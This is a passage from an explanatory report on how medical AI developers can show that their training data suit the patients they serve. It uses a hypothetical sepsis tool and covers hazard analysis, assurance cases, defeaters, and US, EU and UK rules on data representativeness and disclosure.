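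The team used real records from Bradford, in northern England. The dataset had over 42,000 rows, one per patient visit, and more than 14,000 kinds of clinical record. A typical kind of record was missing more than half of its values, because care centres recorded different things and patients missed appointments. The team kept 20 of the most frequently recorded features related to diabetes and filled the gaps with predictions from the other data. It then trained the model and ranked the features by their influence on its predictions, with body mass index (BMI) ranking first.

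Next the team adapted Hazop, a method that chemical engineers devised to find dangerous faults in plants. Analysts take guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "part of", and ask what would happen if the flow of material deviated in each way. In Bradford, the team treated the data going into training as the flow. For "no", they considered an ethnic group missing from the records, and for "more", a dataset with too many patients with high BMI. The table gives the full row for "part of".

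| Step | Entry for "part of", applied to BMI |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some training records have no BMI |
| Cause | Staff did not record BMI consistently |
| Effect | The method of filling gaps biases the model, which then does poorly for patients with high or low BMI |
| Mitigation | Use a gap-filling method that reduces bias; recommend that clinics record BMI in future; show the clinician similar patients from the training data; have the clinician talk to the patient |

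This analysis links missing values to a particular kind of patient. If the software fills in a BMI of 30 for someone whose true BMI is 45, the model may put that person at low risk and the doctor may not offer treatment. The analysis also yields remedies outside the model, which a developer focused only on raising AUROC might miss.

However, the analysis doesn't show how likely these harms are. The team considered it infeasible to calculate the chance of a wrong prediction for each patient, so it looked for ways to reduce the risk at every step. Several of its remedies would be hard to carry out. An expert can't easily review such a large database by hand, and showing doctors similar patients could breach confidentiality. All six rows the team published for BMI rely partly on the doctor's conversation with the patient, which helps only if the doctor has reason to doubt the prediction. The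 team also says it cannot compensate for groups that are completely missing from the data.

Choosing the most frequently recorded features may have hidden risks, because a rare test can matter greatly to a few patients. A clinician on the project noted that missing data can be a sign of illness, since a patient unwell with another condition may not attend the clinic.

The sepsis company could apply the same guidewords to lactate. Under "no", it would identify the hospital whose laboratory closes at night. Under "more", it would identify the excess of patients whose doctors already suspected infection. Under "early", it would check whether some results predate a change of analyser.

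### A claim limited to one hospital

*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents an assurance case for a system that another team built with data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. One neural network turns a three-dimensional scan of the back of the eye into a map of its tissues, and a second uses the map to suggest how urgently a doctor should refer the patient.

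The researchers trained the second network on 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients and tested it on 997 others. Using the scans alone, it matched the two best of eight experts and outperformed the other six. When the experts could also see clinical notes and photographs of the eye, it matched the best five. Picardi and Habli nevertheless limited the claim to Moorfields' own referral pathway. They wrote that they had no evidence the result would generalise, although the hospital serves a wide and diverse population.

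That limit follows from the evidence, because the training and test patients came from the same hospital. Under the same rule, the sepsis company could make a claim only for its two city hospitals. The Moorfields argument also differs in structure from AMLAS, because it presents the datasets as context for a claim about performance and contains no claim that the data themselves are sufficient. A reader can see which data the researchers used but has to judge the quality of those data without stated requirements.

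The claim that the tissue map is independent of the scanning device is broader than its evidence. It rests on the first network performing well on two devices, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.999 for urgent referrals. The second device contributed only 116 test scans, and good results on two devices can't establish that the network would work on a third.

### Four ways the argument can mislead

A model can score well on a biased test set because the test labels may share the errors of the training labels, so good results alone do not prove that the data are sufficient. The verification data have to be independent of the partner sites as well as the developers, because records hidden from the developers could still come from the same hospitals and coders. The NHS advises developers to test clinical performance in systems that they did not use during development. For the sepsis tool, this would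 mean testing at other hospitals and having specialists relabel the cases, since the coders there could make the same mistakes.

A dataset can only be judged complete against a list of patient groups, and the people who write the list may forget patients their hospitals rarely see. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that such lists also leave out how often a system will meet each condition. It proposes a description that includes these frequencies, so that developers can compare it with the training data and find assumptions they didn't know they had made. In the company's case, the comparison would show that 30% of the region's patients are rural but only 5% of those in the data are. It would not reveal a group missing from both the description and the data, so clinicians from the rural hospitals should help write the list.

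The company has to use judgement to set thresholds, because AMLAS does not specify whether it should require 100 or 500 sepsis cases in each combination. Paterson and colleagues describe how to justify the data properties from a safety perspective as an open question. The company can calculate how many test cases it needs from the margin of error in a subgroup test, but someone still has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable. The company should record who made that decision and why, and calculate whether a stricter threshold would change the conclusion.

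Exact numbers can also give false reassurance. *Metric Hub* (2026) applies a set of data quality measures to PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings, and to smaller, deliberately unbalanced versions of it. In a version with a skewed mix of sexes, the score for sex balance fell from 2.00 to 1.47, on a scale from 1 (only one sex present) to 2 (both equally common), but the score for balance between diagnoses improved slightly. A developer who measured only the balance between diagnoses would have preferred the skewed version. The full collection has an age range of 298 years, probably because PTB-XL records patients over 89 as 300 years old to protect their privacy. It would therefore meet any requirement for a wide age range, whatever the patients' real ages.

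Finally, a tidy argument can hide weak evidence. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, link several aviation incidents partly to faults in assurance cases, which can make people overconfident. A common fault is to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. The sepsis company would make this mistake if it claimed the tool was fair to patients with suppressed immune systems because a test on 20 cases had found no significant gap. A neat layout can also distract from simple errors. For example, the cause and effect appear to be swapped in the Bradford hazard table's row about an over-represented ethnic group.

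### Listing reasons the claim could be false

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason that a claim could be false or that its evidence could be unsound. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. For the sepsis tool, this might be a review at a rural hospital in which the tool found only 60% of cases. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. Even if the tool was accurate, the specialists' agreement with it would be weak evidence of that if they had seen its predictions before they relabelled the cases.

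Developers want their own argument to succeed, so they may not look hard for defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic, documented search for them, which can include a counter-case (an assurance case for the opposite conclusion). The company could pay an outside team to argue that its data are insufficient. That team might start with the 12 rural patients over 85.

Gohar and colleagues' taxonomy can serve as a checklist for such a search. One of its seven broad categories concerns the validity of evidence and covers gaps in training data, data that change over time, unsuitable measures and inadequate tests. The team drew the categories from only six published safety arguments, and its examples concern small drones. In one, the training data for a wind model left out the gusts around tall buildings. The medical equivalent would be a tool trained without data from patients in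 a certain ward.

Finding a defeater helps little if the developer doesn't keep a record of it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers for *Defeater Cards* and found that teams often document defeaters poorly and inconsistently, which makes audits easier to game. They propose a standard card that records who raised the doubt, why it matters, where it applies, how the team dealt with it, what risk remains and what should prompt the team to review it again.

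The company could write a card for the doubt, which applies to every rural hospital, that rural patients who reach the city may be healthier than those who don't. In response, specialists could review 300 random admissions of rural patients at their local hospitals. The remaining risk would be the review's margin of error, about 4.5 percentage points, and a change in the rules for transferring patients would be a reason to repeat the review.

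A long list of defeaters can still mislead if most are trivial and easy to answer, and no list can include a danger that nobody has thought of. There is also little evidence so far that these methods make products safer. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies, and Paterson and colleagues support AMLAS with worked examples and case studies, not with a comparison between products developed with and without it. The best argument for these methods is that a reviewer can find and challenge a written assumption much more easily than an unwritten one.

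### Narrowing the intended use

When the evidence covers only some patients, a developer can limit the claim to those patients, as Picardi and Habli did. NHS Digital asks manufacturers to define the intended use and its limits at the start, so that nobody later extends the tool to an unsafe purpose. The sepsis company might claim only that its data are sufficient for urban adults at the two city hospitals.

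A written restriction doesn't stop a nurse from using the tool on a rural patient. The company would have to build the limit into the software, so that the tool gave no score for patients the claim doesn't cover and showed staff the reason. It would also need to check that the software could identify those patients from their records.

Narrowing the claim leaves the excluded patients without the tool. If the company excluded rural patients throughout the region, this would affect about 60,000 of the 200,000 admissions each year. Having no predictions may be better for these patients than having unreliable ones, but excluding them could also remove the company's incentive to collect the missing data. A plan with dates for extending the claim to them would help.

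A narrower claim also doesn't fix faults in the remaining data, such as labels that miss mild sepsis in urban patients. If the company excludes every group with a poor result, the claim can end up covering only patients on whom the tool did well by chance, so the company should confirm the narrower claim on new patients.

### Evidence that would reverse the claim

The company should state in advance which results would make it withdraw the claim. Suppose the tool must find at least 75% of sepsis cases at each hospital, and specialists reviewing a year of admissions at a rural hospital identify 120 cases. If the tool found 78 of them, or 65%, its true sensitivity at that hospital would plausibly be between 56% and 73%, and the claim would be false there.

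A less extreme result is harder to interpret. If the tool found 84 cases, or 70%, the plausible range would be 61% to 77%, which includes the required figure. This result would not disprove the company's claim, but the company has the burden of showing that the tool is safe. It should therefore suspend the claim for that hospital until it has tested enough cases to settle the question.

Other evidence could overturn the claim that the dataset is sufficient, even without a test of the tool. The labels would not be accurate enough if a larger review found that coders had missed 20% of true cases. The claim that the data are relevant would lose its support if a laboratory replaced its lactate analyser, and the data would not be complete if clinicians identified an important group with almost no cases in them.

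Some of these changes happen after the developer has finished the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, uses the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about outside conditions that the developer can't control, and suggests monitoring the safety case while the system is in use. In medicine, Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that had an AMLAS safety case. Once the system was in use, staff encountered a hazard that the developers had not identified during design: the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. This led the team to re-examine its original hazard analysis.

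## What regulators ask for and what developers disclose

An assurance case protects patients only if someone outside the company can examine it. As of December 2026, no binding rule in the United States or the United Kingdom requires a medical AI system's training data to represent its patients. The European Union has passed such a rule, but it does not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, hospitals depend mostly on general device law, voluntary standards and whatever developers choose to publish.

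### The United States

In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for developing medical devices that use machine learning. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their policies, issued its own version in January 2025. The FDA's *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* now refers developers to the IMDRF version.

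The third principle in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is that the characteristics of the intended patients, including age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition, should be "sufficiently represented in a sample of adequate size". This applies to training, testing and monitoring data. The principle also covers where the device is used and the measurements the model takes as input, so the sepsis company would have to consider rural laboratories as well as rural patients. Under the fourth principle, developers should look for any link between training and test data, including shared hospitals and equipment.

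Developers have no legal duty to follow these principles, which the IMDRF describes as "a call to action". They also contain no numbers, so a critic would find little in them to cite if the company claimed that 5% rural patients was sufficient for a region where 30% are rural.

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific. It covers what companies should submit when they apply to sell an AI device, though "should" in FDA guidance means recommended, not required. In October 2026 the agency listed guidance on AI among its priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's report.

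In the draft, the FDA recommends that companies explain how their data represent the intended patients, including disease severity, demographics, equipment and collection sites. It considers a single site "generally not appropriate" for judging representativeness, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate for clinical validation. Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data. If a company doesn't know its patients' ethnicity, for example, it should explain why and justify using the data anyway.

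The company's internal test would fall well short of the FDA's suggestion, because both test hospitals are in one city and both supplied training data. Testing at three of the other eight hospitals would be much better. But a company could follow the suggestion by testing at three large teaching hospitals in Boston, New York and Los Angeles, which would reveal little about performance at small rural hospitals. The FDA mentions community hospitals only as an example of a different setting.

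In the draft, the FDA also warns that validation data may contain the same shortcuts as the training data. It asks companies to describe the uncertainty in their labels and how often the clinicians who assigned them disagreed.

The binding requirements are more general than the FDA's draft guidance. Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, where a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Devices on other routes generally need evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA says information on representativeness helps it make both kinds of decision. A company that ignored the draft would not break the law, but reviewers might ask it more questions.

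*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on later changes to AI devices. A company describes in advance how it will modify a model and test the result, and the FDA reviews this plan with the original application. The sepsis company could use such a plan to add rural records later without a new application for each update, but the company would still need enough evidence to sell the first version.

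### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only one of these laws with a specific article on training data. Under Article 10, the data for a high-risk system must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for its intended purpose. The data must also be statistically suited to the people on whom the system will be used and take account of the geographical setting. Developers must look for harmful biases, try to correct them, and identify gaps in the data.

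An AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, so the sepsis tool would probably qualify. The company would then have to treat the shortage of rural patients in its data as a possible breach of the law. However, the law does not define "sufficiently representative" numerically. Developers expected technical standards to supply more detail, but the standards are late.

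That delay is one reason why the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on sale by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the company started selling its tool in 2027 and never significantly changed the design, Article 10 might never apply to it. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were already on sale, which could affect tools sold to public hospitals.

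Article 10 could also become narrower for medical devices before it takes effect. Under the amended law, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product laws give equal protection, so that it can limit the matching AI Act duties. The European Union says this must not reduce the overall level of protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a law firm's note written before the amendment was adopted, also describes a December 2025 proposal to make device law the main framework for these products. Current device law requires clinical evidence but has no article like Article 10 on training data.

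Developers often can't check for bias because privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The amendment's new Article 4a, which already applies, lets a developer of a high-risk system use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The developer must restrict access to the data, share them with no one else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Article 4a also allows, but does not require, hospitals that use high-risk systems to do the same checks under the same conditions.

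These conditions protect patients but make checks harder to repeat. An outside auditor could not receive the sensitive data, and a company that deleted its ethnicity records after correcting a gap would have to collect them again to see whether the gap had returned.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover medical AI, according to *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*, published by the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Manufacturers must have enough evidence that a device works as intended for its specified use, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock AI In Vitro Diagnostics Simulation Report*. The regulations don't mention training data, but a regulator could still argue that a tool tested only on city patients lacked evidence for rural ones, depending on the use the manufacturer had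 specified.

When a manufacturer applies to run a clinical investigation of a device, the MHRA routinely asks how well the participants represent the intended users. The agency has said it is using the answers to develop new guidance, and that future regulations will strengthen diversity requirements. This application process leaves out tools whose developers rely on old records instead of running an investigation.

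The independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government but cannot make rules, has proposed larger changes. Its main proposals, published on 10 September 2026, include approving new models in stages, monitoring them throughout their use and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers, according to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). The public would also be able to search for safety information about a particular device. The government has promised a formal response.

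HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission wants regulators to treat health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. A large gap between subgroups could then count as a safety fault instead of a separate ethical concern. The commission also found that many AI products are sold as Class I devices, the lowest risk class, on the manufacturer's own declaration. It thinks some may need more oversight before hospitals use them, because little is known about their risks and benefits.

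### Standards for describing data

Researchers have written voluntary standards that go further than most regulators' requirements. The STANDING Together recommendations, published in 2024 by Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, deal with diversity in health datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries helped develop the 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them.

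The dataset's creators should explain in plain language why they collected the data, where the data came from and who might be missing. They should also state how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, because a nurse's guess may differ from a patient's own answer. Developers who use the data should decide in advance which patient groups might be at risk of harm in the intended setting, then report the model's performance for each group and say where there are too few data to judge. The sepsis company would have to name rural patients and people with suppressed immune systems before seeing its results, which would make it harder to leave out a group for which the model performed badly.

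TRIPOD+AI (2024), which Gary Collins and colleagues published in the *BMJ*, is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. The items about data require researchers to:

- describe the sources of the development and test data separately, and say how representative they are;
- give the number, type and location of the hospitals;
- explain how they chose the sample size and handled missing values;
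- report performance with margins of error, including for key subgroups.

Researchers should also mention known health inequalities between groups, and say whether they prepared the data in the same way for each group.

A paper can meet every reporting item and still describe a poor dataset. If the company wrote that all its patients came from two teaching hospitals in one city, it would have reported its sites correctly. PROBAST+AI (2025), by Moons, Damen and colleagues, helps readers judge what such a paper reports. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. Reviewers also judge whether the study applies to the setting of interest. The company's study would raise serious concerns about its applicability to a rural hospital, even if its statistics were perfect.

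None of the three sets a minimum number of patients or, unlike AMLAS, requires the developer to argue that the data are sufficient. They do make weaknesses easier to see. Journals can require TRIPOD+AI before publication, but a company that publishes no paper can avoid it.

### What developers publish

In practice, developers make little information about their testing public. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had approved between 2015 and 2020. Of these summaries, 93 reported no test at more than one site, 59 did not give the number of patients in the test, and only 17 reported that the maker had considered performance in demographic subgroups.

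A later and larger count gave similar results. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared up to 2023. Demographic information was missing for 660 of them (95.5%), the size of the training sample for 368 (53.3%) and the study design for 323 (46.7%). A hospital could therefore compare the demographics of its own patients with those in the test data for only about one device in 22.

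The first figure depends partly on how demographic information is defined. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers almost the same devices. That team found patients' ages in about 18% of the summaries, which suggests that Lin's team used a stricter definition. But the two teams largely agree about ethnicity, which Muralidharan's team found in only 3.6% of summaries.

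Both counts also end before the FDA issued its draft guidance in January 2025, so they can't show whether reporting has improved since then. A 2026 review of commercial radiology products is not encouraging, however, as only 77 of the 545 validation studies it examined (14%) reported on demographic subgroups. Trade secrecy is a less likely explanation for this gap, because these are published studies rather than regulatory summaries. Many of the studies may have had too few patients in each subgroup to report separately.

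### Unreported and untested

A developer may have tested a group even if the public summary gives no figure for it. The FDA asks companies for much more in the confidential application than in the summary, including the names of the sites, the distribution of patient characteristics and an analysis by subgroup. In the EU, the technical documentation goes to the authorities and to the outside body that assesses the device, and hospitals have no general right to read it.

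Suppose two companies sell sepsis tools, and both publish only an overall sensitivity of 80% on 20,000 admissions. One gave the regulator separate results for rural patients, people over 85 and people with suppressed immune systems, while the other never calculated them. A hospital can't tell from the published figures which company did the subgroup analysis. It also can't assume that the regulator saw good results, because the disclosure studies cover only public information.

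The 95.5% figure is good evidence that hospitals lack information, but weak evidence about how many devices have subgroup gaps. Researchers can't determine that number from the summaries either. They would need access to the confidential applications or new tests of the devices.

### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Companies have some good reasons to keep details private. Finding, cleaning and labelling records is expensive, and a competitor could copy a labelling method. Partner hospitals may not want their names made public. Publishing details about small groups also puts patients' privacy at risk. If a company published the ages, home districts and outcomes of 12 rural patients over 85 with sepsis, neighbours might recognise some of them. The FDA tells companies in its draft to leave trade secrets, confidential commercial information and patient identifiers out of the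 public summary.

Buyers may also misread results from small subgroups. If a company reported that its tool found 10 of 20 cases in people with suppressed immune systems, a rival could advertise that it "misses half". The company could reply that the true sensitivity might be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, but a buyer might still prefer a competitor that had published nothing. Requiring every company to publish the same figures would remove this disadvantage for companies that test carefully.

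The argument for disclosure is strongest for simple counts. The company could publish that it trained its tool on 80,000 admissions to two city teaching hospitals, that 5% of the patients were rural, and that the tool found 80% of sepsis cases overall but 60% in people over 85. None of this would help a competitor build the same tool, since the competitor would still need the records. A rural hospital could see from these figures almost immediately that it needed more evidence.

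Secrecy also weakens the incentive to collect better data. A company that spent a year gathering records from rural hospitals would earn nothing from the improvement if buyers couldn't see it. The FDA notes that the public has consistently asked for more information about how AI devices are designed and tested, and that research has linked model cards (short standard summaries of a model) to greater trust among users.

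Greater trust in a tool is useful only if the tool is reliable, and disclosure doesn't fix a faulty model. A nurse on a night shift is unlikely to remember a table in the manual, and the FDA cautions that telling users about a significant risk, including poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control it.

### What a hospital can ask for

A hospital can ask a developer for more information than the regulator publishes, because it can refuse to buy the product. The table lists what a rural hospital could request about the sepsis tool and the answers an honest company would have to give. The FDA recommends including most of the requested information in a device's labelling.

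| Request | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Type and location of the hospitals that supplied data | Two teaching hospitals in one city |
| Sepsis cases in each subgroup of the training data | 200 in rural patients, 12 of them over 85 |
| Whether the test hospitals also supplied training data | Yes, both of them |
| Sensitivity in each subgroup, with the margin of error | 60% in people over 85, and plausibly from 47% to 71% |
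| How the company decided who had sepsis | From billing codes, which may miss mild cases |
| Equipment on which the company tested the tool | The blood analysers at the two city hospitals |
| Whether the tool scores patients outside its intended use | Yes, including children |

The company could share anything sensitive under a confidentiality agreement and combine very small groups to protect patients' privacy. If it still refused to give results for a group, the hospital should treat that group as untested, because doctors can't use results they haven't seen.

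In the US, a company that uses the 510(k) route may file a statement instead of a public summary, promising to send its safety and effectiveness information, apart from trade secrets and patient details, to anyone who asks in writing, including buyers. In the EU, the AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups and the data behind it. This requirement takes effect for medical devices on the same date as Article 10.

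The contract matters as much as the documents. HTN reports that the British commission wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden. A rural hospital could insist on a silent test before it pays, notice of every retraining, and the right to stop using the tool if sensitivity falls below an agreed level. It would also need the tool's past predictions in a usable format to repeat its local tests.

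Small hospitals have little bargaining power, so the ten hospitals in the region could negotiate together, share one analyst and require the missing rural data as a condition of the sale.
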